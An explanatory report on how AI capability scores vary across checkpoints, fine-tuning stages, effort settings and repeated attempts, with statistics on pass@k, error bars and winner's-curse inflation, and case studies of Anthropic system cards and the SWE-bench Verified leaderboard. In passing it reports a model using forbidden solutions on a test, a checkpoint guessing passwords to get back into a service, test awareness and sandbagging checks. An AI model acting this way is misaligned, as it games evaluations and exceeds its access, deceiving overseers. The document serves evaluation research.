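# Reporting AI capability evaluations across checkpoints, fine-tuning stages and interaction lengths

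## What a capability score depends on

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, and usually report the share it completes as its score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, customers and researchers use them to choose between models, and governments and companies' safety teams use them to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. One model can have many scores on the same test, and whoever writes the report decides which to print. A score still commonly appears next to a model's name as though it were a fixed property of the model.

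OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how a score can depend on fine-tuning, the number of answers allowed and how those answers are counted. The researchers wrote 164 Python problems, a test they named HumanEval, and marked each answer by running it against automatic checks. They compared versions of a language model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), giving each version one try at each problem. The general-purpose version solved none. Codex, which they made by fine-tuning such a model (training it further on a chosen body of material) on public code, solved 28.8%, and more fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised the score to 37.7%. The researchers then had the last version write 100 answers to each problem. It scored 44.5% when they kept only the answer to which the model had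 assigned the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they counted a problem as solved if any of the 100 answers passed.

All five figures are correct, and each belongs to a particular combination of model version and test conditions. The version depends on the checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training, and on the fine-tuning stages it has been through. The conditions include the interaction length, which is how long the model may work on a task, and the elicitation, which is the work evaluators put into getting the model to show what it can do. Elicitation covers prompts, tools, extra fine-tuning and larger budgets, and even small choices can change a score substantially. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, gave several models the same multiple-choice science questions in two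 common prompt styles. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in one style and 72.4% in the other. With the same switch, Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give.

### From pretraining to the deployed system

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Most developers don't release their intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI released those of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for each stage. The 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then went through a much shorter "midtraining" on material rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and was finally trained on long documents. Its average on a group of mathematics tests was 48.4 after pretraining and 69.7 after midtraining,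 then fell to 61.4 after the long-document training, which let the model handle texts of up to about 65,000 tokens.

Later checkpoints therefore do not always score higher, although scores generally rise steeply over training. *How2Everything* (2026) tests models on step-by-step how-to instructions. On its benchmark, the older OLMo 2 7B scored 0.09 early in pretraining, 10.43 at the end of pretraining and 22.29 after midtraining. A one-billion-parameter model from the same family fell from 6.39 to 5.96 during the fine-tuning that followed midtraining.

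Fine-tuning turns the resulting base model, which merely continues text, into an assistant. In instruction tuning the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good results, often on problems where a program can check the answer. The order varies: in the list of models in *Represented but misread* (2026), reinforcement learning comes before preference tuning for Apertus 1.5 8B and after it for OLMo 2 7B. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues give these scores among others:

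| Checkpoint | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | PopQA (factual recall) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 66.2 | 33.1 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| After preference tuning | 70.7 | 37.0 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| After reinforcement learning (version 3.0) | 72.5 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| After longer reinforcement learning (version 3.1) | 78.1 | 30.9 | 69.1 | 83.6 |

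Mathematics scores improve at every stage, while factual recall and chat scores peak after preference tuning. Taking the best figure from each column would therefore combine results from different checkpoints.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can be a stage of its own or part of the others. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as a model that cannot do it, so evaluators who want to know what a model could do may ask for a helpful-only model, a version the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The release candidate is the checkpoint the developer proposes to release. The developer builds the deployed system around it by adding standing instructions, tools, and often classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A score from the public product measures the combined performance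 of the model and these additions.

The developer largely decides which version an outside evaluator tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the replies but not look inside the model. This access may or may not include earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version or the ability to switch off the classifiers. Evaluators also tend to have days rather than weeks to test the model. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may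 keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

### Interaction length and repeated attempts

Evaluators measure interaction length in several units. Tokens are the units of text that the model processes, and a token budget limits how many it may use on one attempt. A turn is one action by the model and the response from its surroundings. A tool call is one run of a program or a search. An attempt is a fresh start at the same task. Some evaluators set a time limit, although how much a model gets done in an hour depends on the hardware. These units have no fixed conversion rate, because a model can use a million tokens in ten long turns or in a thousand short ones.

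Ettinger and colleagues limited every model in their comparison to 32,000 tokens and noted that some would probably do better with more. The developers of K2-V2, one of those models, use 128,000. Many current models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which influences how much reasoning they write before answering. Its effect varies by test. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reports on its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) page that raising the setting from high to maximum increased the model's score from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 but left it at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation had too little time before release to run ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort.

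A model's score on long tasks depends heavily on the harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model prompts, tools, memory and retries. Some harnesses use compaction, which means summarising the earlier parts of a long run so that the model can continue within its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve scores for one model on one test, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9% across six effort settings and two harnesses.

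For repeated attempts there is a standard measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. An evaluator could make *k* attempts and see whether any of them works, but the result would vary a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made a larger number of attempts, *n*, counted the *c* that succeeded, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

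where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain nothing but failures, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success. Suppose that a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 2 succeed. There are 252 ways to pick 5 attempts out of the 10, and 56 ways to pick 5 out of the 8 failures. Pass@5 is then 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while pass@1 is 20%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased. For a whole test the evaluator averages the result over the tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for the method: the attempts must be independent of one another, and *n* must be reasonably large relative to *k* if the estimate is to be stable. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for values of *k* up to 100.

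A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. This is why Codex scored 77.5% when the tests themselves picked out the good answer, but 44.5% when the researchers had to choose using only the model's own probabilities. The choice of *k* can also reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. On any one attempt, model A solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and model B with 5%, 10% and 25%. A leads by 53% to 13% on a single attempt, but B leads by about 84% to 67% after 20 attempts, because A is still almost certain to fail the hardest problem.

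### Chance variation

Some of the difference between any two scores is luck. If a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). This is roughly how far the score should be expected to fall from the model's average over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a score of 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which here is from about 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks.

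The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but questions about the same passage are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test called DROP was three times as large once he allowed for this grouping. To compare two models on the same questions, he recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, and this method removes the variation they share. It could matter for Codex. If 28.8% and 37.7% are treated as single runs on two separate sets of 164 problems, the difference of 8.9 points has a standard error of about 5.2 points and is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. The question-by-question results might well settle the matter, but the two percentages alone are not enough to tell.

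Rerunning a model on the same questions also changes its score, because models generate text partly at random. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 points on the broader MMLU exam. Their paper reports GPQA scores of both 57.5 and 56.7 for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a difference of 0.8 points, well below the 1.5-point standard deviation. Reporting the highest of several noisy scores also biases the result upward, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

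### Product, comparison and rule-out claims

Which score to report depends on the claim it has to support. A product claim is about how well the released system works for its users. A comparison claim is that one model does better than another. A rule-out claim is that no version of a model reaches a stated threshold of dangerous capability, however hard someone tries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar division, and also covers tests of safeguards.

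The relevant score for a product claim is that of the deployed version, run on a budget customers would pay for and usually given a single attempt. Overestimating is the serious mistake, because a company that expects 77.5% of its programming problems solved and gets 37.7% will have planned its work around performance the tool does not deliver. Commercial incentives also encourage overestimates. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements and write of pressure to choose favourable tasks and flattering prompts. Even a modest score may belong to the wrong version. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant built on Codex, ran on a distinct production version, so strictly speaking none of the five HumanEval scores was a score for the product.

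When comparing models, fair conditions matter more than favourable ones, because an error that lowers both models' scores equally does not change the difference between them. Identical conditions can still be unfair. For example, the same prompt change had opposite effects on Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.

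A rule-out claim has to cover much more than the product, because people who want to misuse a model may find ways around its refusals, fine-tune it if they can, build a better harness or make many more attempts. One success by any of these routes refutes the claim, and a low score from a weak test is poor evidence for it. Underestimating a capability is the more serious mistake here, because it may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. This mistake is easy to make if a model succeeds at a dangerous task on, say, 3% of attempts. Evaluators who try 20 times will more often than not see no successes, and the standard-error formula will then give an error of zero. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

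For capability claims of this sort, OpenAI treats avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. Under-elicitation means that the test setup keeps a model below what it could achieve. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants evaluators to call it a lower bound. Charnock and colleagues count overestimates among the errors that better access would reduce, and a developer who acts on an overestimate may delay or restrict a harmless model. OpenAI also warns that, in tests of safeguards, too generous a budget can exaggerate a danger. But a developer who has been too cautious can test again and lift the restriction, whereas a developer can't recall a dangerous model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, after publishing them.

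## Anthropic's system cards: reporting the highest score among training checkpoints

Anthropic publishes a system card with each Claude model, a document describing the tests it ran before release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has separate chapters for product claims and rule-out claims. The product chapter covers coding, mathematics, web search and office work, largely in comparison with rival models. The rule-out chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, the dangers Anthropic has promised to test for under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Scores in the product chapter generally describe the model that customers can use, while many in the rule-out chapter come from whichever checkpoint scored highest, which Anthropic may never have released.

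During training, Anthropic tested several checkpoints (it calls them snapshots) that had already had broad safety training, several helpful-only checkpoints and the release candidate. It ran each checkpoint more than once on tasks where a model uses tools over many steps. Some checkpoints were stronger on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on tests of cyberattacks or autonomous work. Anthropic took what it calls a conservative approach and included all checkpoints' scores in the final assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide which safeguards a model needs, also considered how scores had changed during training. For each automated test of biological risk, Anthropic reports the highest score across all the checkpoints.

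Anthropic could not do the same for tests that involve people. In one trial, experts with PhDs had three days to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without the model's help. Anthropic ran this trial and its expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, on a helpful-only version of one earlier checkpoint. It compared automated scores and concluded that this checkpoint was about as capable as the released model in the relevant areas.

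Anthropic also relied mainly on the human trials and red-teamers to assess the more serious of its two biological thresholds, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. By February the automated tests for this threshold were largely saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for them to rule anything out. Experts using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors in their protocols, and Anthropic would have stopped treating the trial as grounds for a rule-out only if the average had fallen below 1.8. The highest-score rule therefore had little effect on this assessment, because the deciding evidence came from a single checkpoint.

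The July card for Claude Opus 5, a later model, has a similar mixture:

| Type of result | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Product benchmarks | Final model | Final model |
| Automated biology tests | Highest score among checkpoints | Highest score among checkpoints |
| Human trials and expert red-teaming | One earlier helpful-only checkpoint | Not run |
| Automated AI research tests | Mostly the best of 30 runs | One earlier checkpoint |

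Anthropic gives a practical reason for reporting the best of 30 runs on the AI research tests. A review of the Opus 4.6 results had found technical faults, such as grading failures, that could have affected some scores. Anthropic argued that these would not change the overall results because there were so many runs and it usually reported the maximum. This argument holds for faults that lower a score, but a fault that raises one is likely to produce the maximum. The same review found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a test of making code run faster. Anthropic does not say that any of these became a headline result, but a developer that reports maximum scores has to check the best run especially carefully.

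### What a virology score of 0.802 establishes

For each chemical and biological evaluation, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the highest score across checkpoints as an estimate of the model's "capability ceiling". Anthropic ran these tests on multiple checkpoints and on a helpful-only version. Several of the tests concern a threshold Anthropic calls CB-1, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

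In two of the tests, both long virology tasks, the model uses tools to design the process of acquiring a dangerous virus from start to finish. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other. A third test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has questions that combine text and images, and the model must select all the correct answers and no incorrect ones. Opus 5 scored 0.59, and experts averaged 0.221.

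On the multimodal test, Opus 5 beat the expert average by 37 percentage points. Even if the test had only 100 questions, the standard error of its score would be about five points, so neither chance nor choosing the best checkpoint could plausibly explain the gap. At least one version of Opus 5 answers these virology questions far better than the average expert in the comparison, although that doesn't show it could do the work in a laboratory.

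The score of 0.802 means only that at least one checkpoint, on at least one occasion, produced work that the graders placed just above the threshold. The released model may not normally do so. If six checkpoints all had a true average of 0.76, and their measured scores varied by a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest of the six would typically be about 0.81.

Opus 5's score of 0.802 may be the best of five attempts by the best checkpoint. Anthropic labelled the Opus 4.6 scores on these tasks, 0.79 and 0.9, as "max of 5", presumably meaning the best of five attempts, and it changed the tests for Opus 5 only to keep them compatible with its tools and infrastructure. On the influenza task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, below the earlier Opus 4.5 (0.845) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.89), even though Anthropic found it better than both across its biology tests overall. Since a model that is better overall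 can score 0.1 lower on one task, a margin of 0.002 is negligible.

The highest score among checkpoints is also a poor estimate of the most a model can do. It tends to exceed the best checkpoint's average performance because selecting the maximum favors scores raised by chance (the winner's curse). Under-elicitation lowers the score, and testing more checkpoints only partly corrects for this.

Whether the score was above or below 0.80 made no difference here, because Anthropic had already decided to treat Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and to apply the corresponding protections. It did so because Opus 5 was broadly more capable than earlier models it had treated that way. The scores matter more for comparing Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The more serious threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced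 team would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross this threshold and is less capable than Mythos 5 in this area. On the automated tests, however, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. On the multimodal test, for example, it scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

To compare two maxima, a reader needs to know how many results each was chosen from, because a model with more checkpoints has more chances of a high score. Anthropic's account of its chemical and biological tests mentions only "multiple" checkpoints, without giving their number or the spread of their scores. It gives more detail about an RNA sequence design test in the same chapter, for which Anthropic made eight attempts with each model and plotted the individual results. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a passage about a check for sandbagging, which is deliberate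 underperformance by the model. For this check, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts of its dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a helpful-only version, so it had run such tests on at least four versions of Opus 4.6.

SecureBio, which developed the multimodal virology test with the Center for AI Safety, labelled its results more precisely in a report on one unreleased model. It said that it had tested the more recent of two checkpoints and named the reasoning setting, so readers know which version produced the result and that it was not picked from a long list. SecureBio also noted that two other models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests, and it corrected for this when comparing scores.

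Some of the evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 came from a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 requested designs. Anthropic ran an early checkpoint of Opus 5 twice, at two effort settings. One run produced 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal, and the other produced none. Anthropic says it has not repeated these experiments at scale. The highest-score rule is meant to guard against relying on a failure by one early checkpoint, since a later checkpoint might have succeeded, but Anthropic used such a failure as evidence for the less worrying conclusion that Opus 5 is weaker.

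### Combining the best results of different checkpoints

Reporting the highest score on each test can produce a set of scores that no single checkpoint achieved. Suppose an early helpful-only checkpoint scores 0.85 on a planning task and 0.40 on virology questions, while the release candidate scores 0.70 and 0.60. The reported scores would be 0.85 and 0.60, but neither checkpoint is that good at both. Anthropic found that different checkpoints of Opus 4.6 led in different fields, which suggests that its pooled results also combine scores from different checkpoints. Taking the best figure from each column of the Olmo 3 table would do the same.

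Pooling the highest scores across checkpoints is often acceptable for a rule-out claim, because the pooled scores are at least as high as those of every checkpoint tested. If they fall below a level that any dangerous model would have to reach, all the checkpoints fall below it too. But pooled scores can exceed every threshold even if each checkpoint failed at something essential. When a model passes a rule-out threshold, Anthropic concludes that the test can no longer rule the danger out, not that the danger is present.

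An ability that only one checkpoint displayed is also worth counting for practical reasons. Checkpoints from the same training run have much in common, so modest fine-tuning or a better prompt might bring the ability back in another version. The final model may also still be able to do a task that it refuses. A developer that is still deciding which checkpoint to release can use the pooled result whichever one it chooses.

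The argument is weaker when a dangerous act requires several abilities at once. Anthropic describes the routes to a biological weapon as long processes that often have bottlenecks, where one missing skill can stop the whole attempt. One of its tests involves evading the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The model must design fragments that both pass the screening and assemble correctly. In the Opus 4.6 results, every model managed one or the other, but none reliably managed both. If Anthropic had combined the best evasion score from one checkpoint with the best assembly score from another, the model would have appeared able to do the whole job. The same error can go unnoticed when the two abilities are measured in separate tests.

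A cautious assessment can allow for this by starting with the pooled scores and, if they are high, checking each checkpoint's results across all the tests. Anthropic must have these results for its automated tests, since it ran them on every checkpoint in the comparison. Publishing them would let outsiders see whether one checkpoint came close to the pooled scores on all of those tests or whether the high scores came from different checkpoints.

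### Averages and fixed settings for product benchmarks

In the product chapter of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic generally reports the average of five runs of the final model at maximum reasoning effort. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the model averaged 80.84% over 25 runs. It scored 81.4% with a longer prompt that told it to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests before attempting the problem. The summary table gives the lower score, rounded to 80.8%, which puts Opus 4.6 just behind its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at 80.9%, whereas the higher score would have made it appear ahead.

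On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks require work in a computer's command line, Anthropic ran each task 15 times at maximum effort. It also reported results for lower settings, with the saving in output tokens:

| Effort setting | Score | Output tokens compared with maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55.1% | 40% fewer |
| Medium | 61.1% | 23% fewer |
| Maximum | 65.4% | |

Customers can use these figures to decide whether another four or ten points are worth the additional tokens. The headline score is again the highest of the three, but Anthropic chose it by the same rule it used for most of the table. Anthropic also reported the more favorable score for a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in the harness Anthropic used for Claude and 64.7% in OpenAI's own, and the summary table lists the higher figure under GPT-5.2.

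The rule lowered Anthropic's reported score on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools over several steps. Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort and 62.7% at high effort, one setting lower. Anthropic says it put the lower score in the table, and the higher one in a footnote, "to avoid cherry-picking". The higher score would have been the best in the table, while the lower one was behind Opus 4.5 (62.3%) and GPT-5.2 (60.6%). The footnote is also useful to customers, who may get better results from the cheaper setting. Maximum effort is not always best for later models either. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the entry for a simulated vending-machine business to show that Fable 5 had done best at high effort, not maximum.

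Anthropic did not use fixed settings throughout the product chapter. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it turned off extended reasoning because Opus 4.6 scored higher without it. Anthropic disclosed this reason, but it still chose the setting for its result. A later edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%, after improved checks found three more questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration.

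The number of attempts allowed also differs between the two kinds of claim. Anthropic's main result for Opus 4.6 on WebArena, a set of website tasks, is 68.0% with a single attempt, and a separate table shows that the model succeeded at least once in five attempts on 74.0% of tasks. The summary of cyber risks instead reports a score of about 100% on the Cybench test with 30 attempts allowed.

### Selecting a checkpoint because it passes

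Repeated testing during training can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer runs the same safety tests on successive checkpoints, uses the results to guide further training and releases the first version that does well enough. That version will have passed the tests however it behaves outside them. It may have learned to behave well only in the situations tested. A capable model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would also pass.

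Luck alone can have this effect. If a checkpoint misbehaves in 3% of situations of a certain type, it has a 22% chance of passing a test of 50 such situations without a failure. If the developer tests eight equally flawed checkpoints, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 86%. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a perfect record from the best of several checkpoints is still weaker evidence than the same record from the only one tested.

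The highest-score rule partly addresses this objection. On a test of dangerous capability, passing means scoring low, so a developer could try to release the checkpoint with the lowest score. If the report gives the highest score from any checkpoint, that choice doesn't change the reported score. Testing helpful-only versions also makes it harder for safety training to hide an ability. But the rule applies to capabilities, and it doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a favorable checkpoint when testing whether the final model refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly, because those tests are about the final model.

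Developers can also reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training until the end, or by asking testers to invent new situations instead of repeating old ones. New situations are better than a fixed list, but the problem returns if the developer keeps adjusting the model until the testers stop finding faults. Observing many checkpoints can also strengthen the final assessment, because a hidden tendency has more chances to appear. For example, Anthropic reports that an intermediate checkpoint of Opus 5, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, which the company would have missed if it had examined only the final version.

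Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. Anthropic found that Opus 5 had an elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models. Its main precaution was to use real company code and realistic working environments in its audits, and it thought the awareness was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. That judgement concerns how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and passing more tests of the same kind would do little to confirm it.

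Selection can affect product scores too. Averaging 25 runs removes most of the luck in individual runs, but if a developer chose the release candidate partly for its high SWE-bench score, the average still includes some of the luck in that choice. Testing on problems that weren't used to make the choice would avoid this.

### How the practice has changed

Anthropic was already testing multiple checkpoints before Opus 4.6. In February 2026, it wrote that it had seen the same differences between checkpoints in earlier Claude 4 models. Anthropic's November *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a section called "Iterative model evaluations", the same heading the company uses to describe its procedure for Opus 4.6.

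Between February and July, the rule became narrower. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic pooled the scores of all checkpoints across biology, cyberattacks and autonomous work, and its biology tests included several helpful-only versions. For Opus 5, it stated the rule only for chemical and biological tests and mentioned one helpful-only version. It ran the AI research tests on one earlier checkpoint that it judged representative of the final model. Those tests no longer affected its decision, because Opus 5, like other recent models, had exceeded the best human performance on all but two of them.

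In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. That comparison does not show which checkpoints Anthropic used for its biology tests, and the rule stated for Opus 5 may not apply to these models or to Claude Opus 5.5, the next model in the Opus line. A higher biology score for Opus 5.5 would be clear evidence of progress only if Anthropic chose that score in the same way and from a similar number of checkpoints.

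## SWE-bench Verified: how much choosing the best result inflates it

The public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified lists every result competing for the highest score, unlike Anthropic's account of its biology tests. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used the leaderboard to estimate the winner's curse. (SOTA stands for "state of the art", meaning a record score.) Their February 2026 snapshot covers 173 entries, each a model together with the harness that runs it, and records which of the 500 tasks each entry solved. Two entries, both using Claude Opus 4.5, shared first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that selection had inflated this score by 0.90 percentage points, giving a corrected score of 78.3%.

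The correction amounts to four or five tasks, and developers often claim the record by similar margins. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points (four tasks), and 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. That comparison is rough, because the estimate is for the leaders of February 2026 and inflation may have been different when earlier records were set. A four-task gain can also be real. The old and new leaders attempted the same tasks, so the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends would test any one record more directly.

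The order of the leading entries is very uncertain. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly re-ranked the entries on random selections of the tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry, which scored 78.8%, came first 26.4% of the time. They identified a leading group of 13 entries whose order the test could not determine. A stricter criterion enlarged the group to 29. The original 13 include Claude Opus 4.5 in another harness, with a score of 76.8%, so the leaderboard gives only weak evidence about which harness works best with that model.

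### Estimating the inflation by resampling tasks

Ideally, researchers would test all 173 entries on many fresh sets of 500 tasks and measure how far the winner's score in each set exceeded its long-run average. Xu and colleagues had only one set, so they used a bootstrap, a method that imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. In their version, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, *N* is the number of tasks in the benchmark and *m* is the smaller number drawn each time. For SWE-bench Verified, *N* is 500 and *m* is 268, which is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down. The procedure for first place is:

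1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing the same task to come up more than once, and keep every entry's result on each task drawn.
2. Score all 173 entries on these tasks and rank them.
3. Take the entry that came first and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the resample.
4. Do this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, and subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

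For an entry in position *k*, the adjustment is

b(k) = √(m/N) × average over resamples of (resample score − full score)

where both scores belong to whichever entry ranked *k*th in that resample. The square root is there because chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so a ranking on 268 tasks exaggerates the luck in a ranking on 500. The average difference for first place was about 1.5 points, which gives an adjustment of 1.12 points. The tied leaders received 0.90 because Xu and colleagues averaged the adjustments for first and second place and applied the result to both.

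Drawing all 500 tasks each time would be simpler but would usually underestimate the role of luck among closely matched entries. Suppose two entries are equally able and one leads by a few tasks by chance. A full-sized resample adds about as much noise as the original ranking had, so the lead persists in many resamples and looks partly like a real advantage. A smaller resample adds more noise, which overwhelms the lead, so chance determines which entry wins, as it did in the original ranking. If *m* is too small, however, the noise also hides real differences.

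Xu and colleagues illustrated this with two simulated models whose true success rates on 500 tasks were 50.0% and 50.5%. The winner's score averaged 51.51%, but its true success rate averaged 50.28%, an inflation of 1.23 points. The correction reduced the inflation to 0.22 points. The weaker model still won 43.4% of the time, and adjusting the score cannot change that. When they widened the true gap to 10 points, the stronger model nearly always won and the inflation was only 0.008 points, but the correction still subtracted about 0.18 points.

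### Testing the correction

To check the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues used sample splitting. They randomly divided each benchmark's tasks into two halves, then ranked the entries and calculated the adjustment using only one half. They compared the result with the winner's score on the other half, which selection had not inflated because those tasks played no part in choosing the winner. They repeated this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. Averaged across the benchmarks, the size of the winner's mean error fell from 2.38 points before correction to 0.73 afterwards. For SWE-bench Verified, it fell from 1.96 to 0.18.

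These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboard because each half has only half the tasks. Dividing 1.96 by √2 suggests that choosing a single winner on all 500 tasks inflates its score by about 1.4 points. Xu and colleagues got a similar figure, 1.41, by simulating leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores. Both figures are somewhat higher than the bootstrap's 1.12, so the published correction may be slightly too small. Their results for other values of *m* also suggest this. The default gave the smallest adjustment for first place of the six settings they compared, and drawing only 12 tasks at a time raised it to 1.91.

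The correction does not improve every score. In the split test of SWE-bench Verified, the second-placed entry's score was 0.66 points too high, and the method subtracted 1.38, leaving it about 0.7 points too low. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has just 50 tasks, the winner's score was 7.83 points too high before correction and still 3.22 points too high after it.

Small benchmarks had the largest adjustments for first place, up to 3.86 points on that 50-task test, compared with 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks. Halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks, as it does for the standard error. Xu and colleagues calculated that SWE-bench Verified would need roughly 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to half a point, if the entries and the type of task stayed the same.

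The method assumes a fixed set of entries and treats the tasks as independent draws from one larger population. Each draw keeps all the results on a task together, which accounts for entries tending to fail the same tasks. The mathematical guarantee also relies on an idealised assumption that the entries fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. Independence is doubtful because all 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. Xu and colleagues' estimate of the inflation is more robust to this problem than their account of which entries are tied. When they let tasks from the same repository vary together, the adjustment for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading group shrank from 13 entries to 4.

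The correction does not account for faults in the tasks themselves. If a task's automatic checks reject correct solutions, or if a model saw the solution during training, every resample that contains the task has the same fault. The corrected score of 78.3% estimates what the leaders would achieve on more tasks of the same kind, with the same faults, and does not establish that these tasks measure useful programming ability. The calculation also leaves out results that nobody submitted. If a developer tries ten versions privately and enters the best, that selection is not visible in the public data. The same concern applies to private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

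### The same bias among checkpoints

A developer who reports the highest score among several checkpoints makes the same kind of selection on a smaller scale. Suppose that five checkpoints are equally able, each with a true success rate of 50%, and that the developer tests each once on 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of five percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the largest of five will on average be 1.163 standard errors above zero. This multiplier is a known property of the normal distribution. The expected inflation of the highest score is therefore

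5 × 1.163 ≈ 5.8 points

so the developer would typically report about 56% for a model that succeeds half the time.

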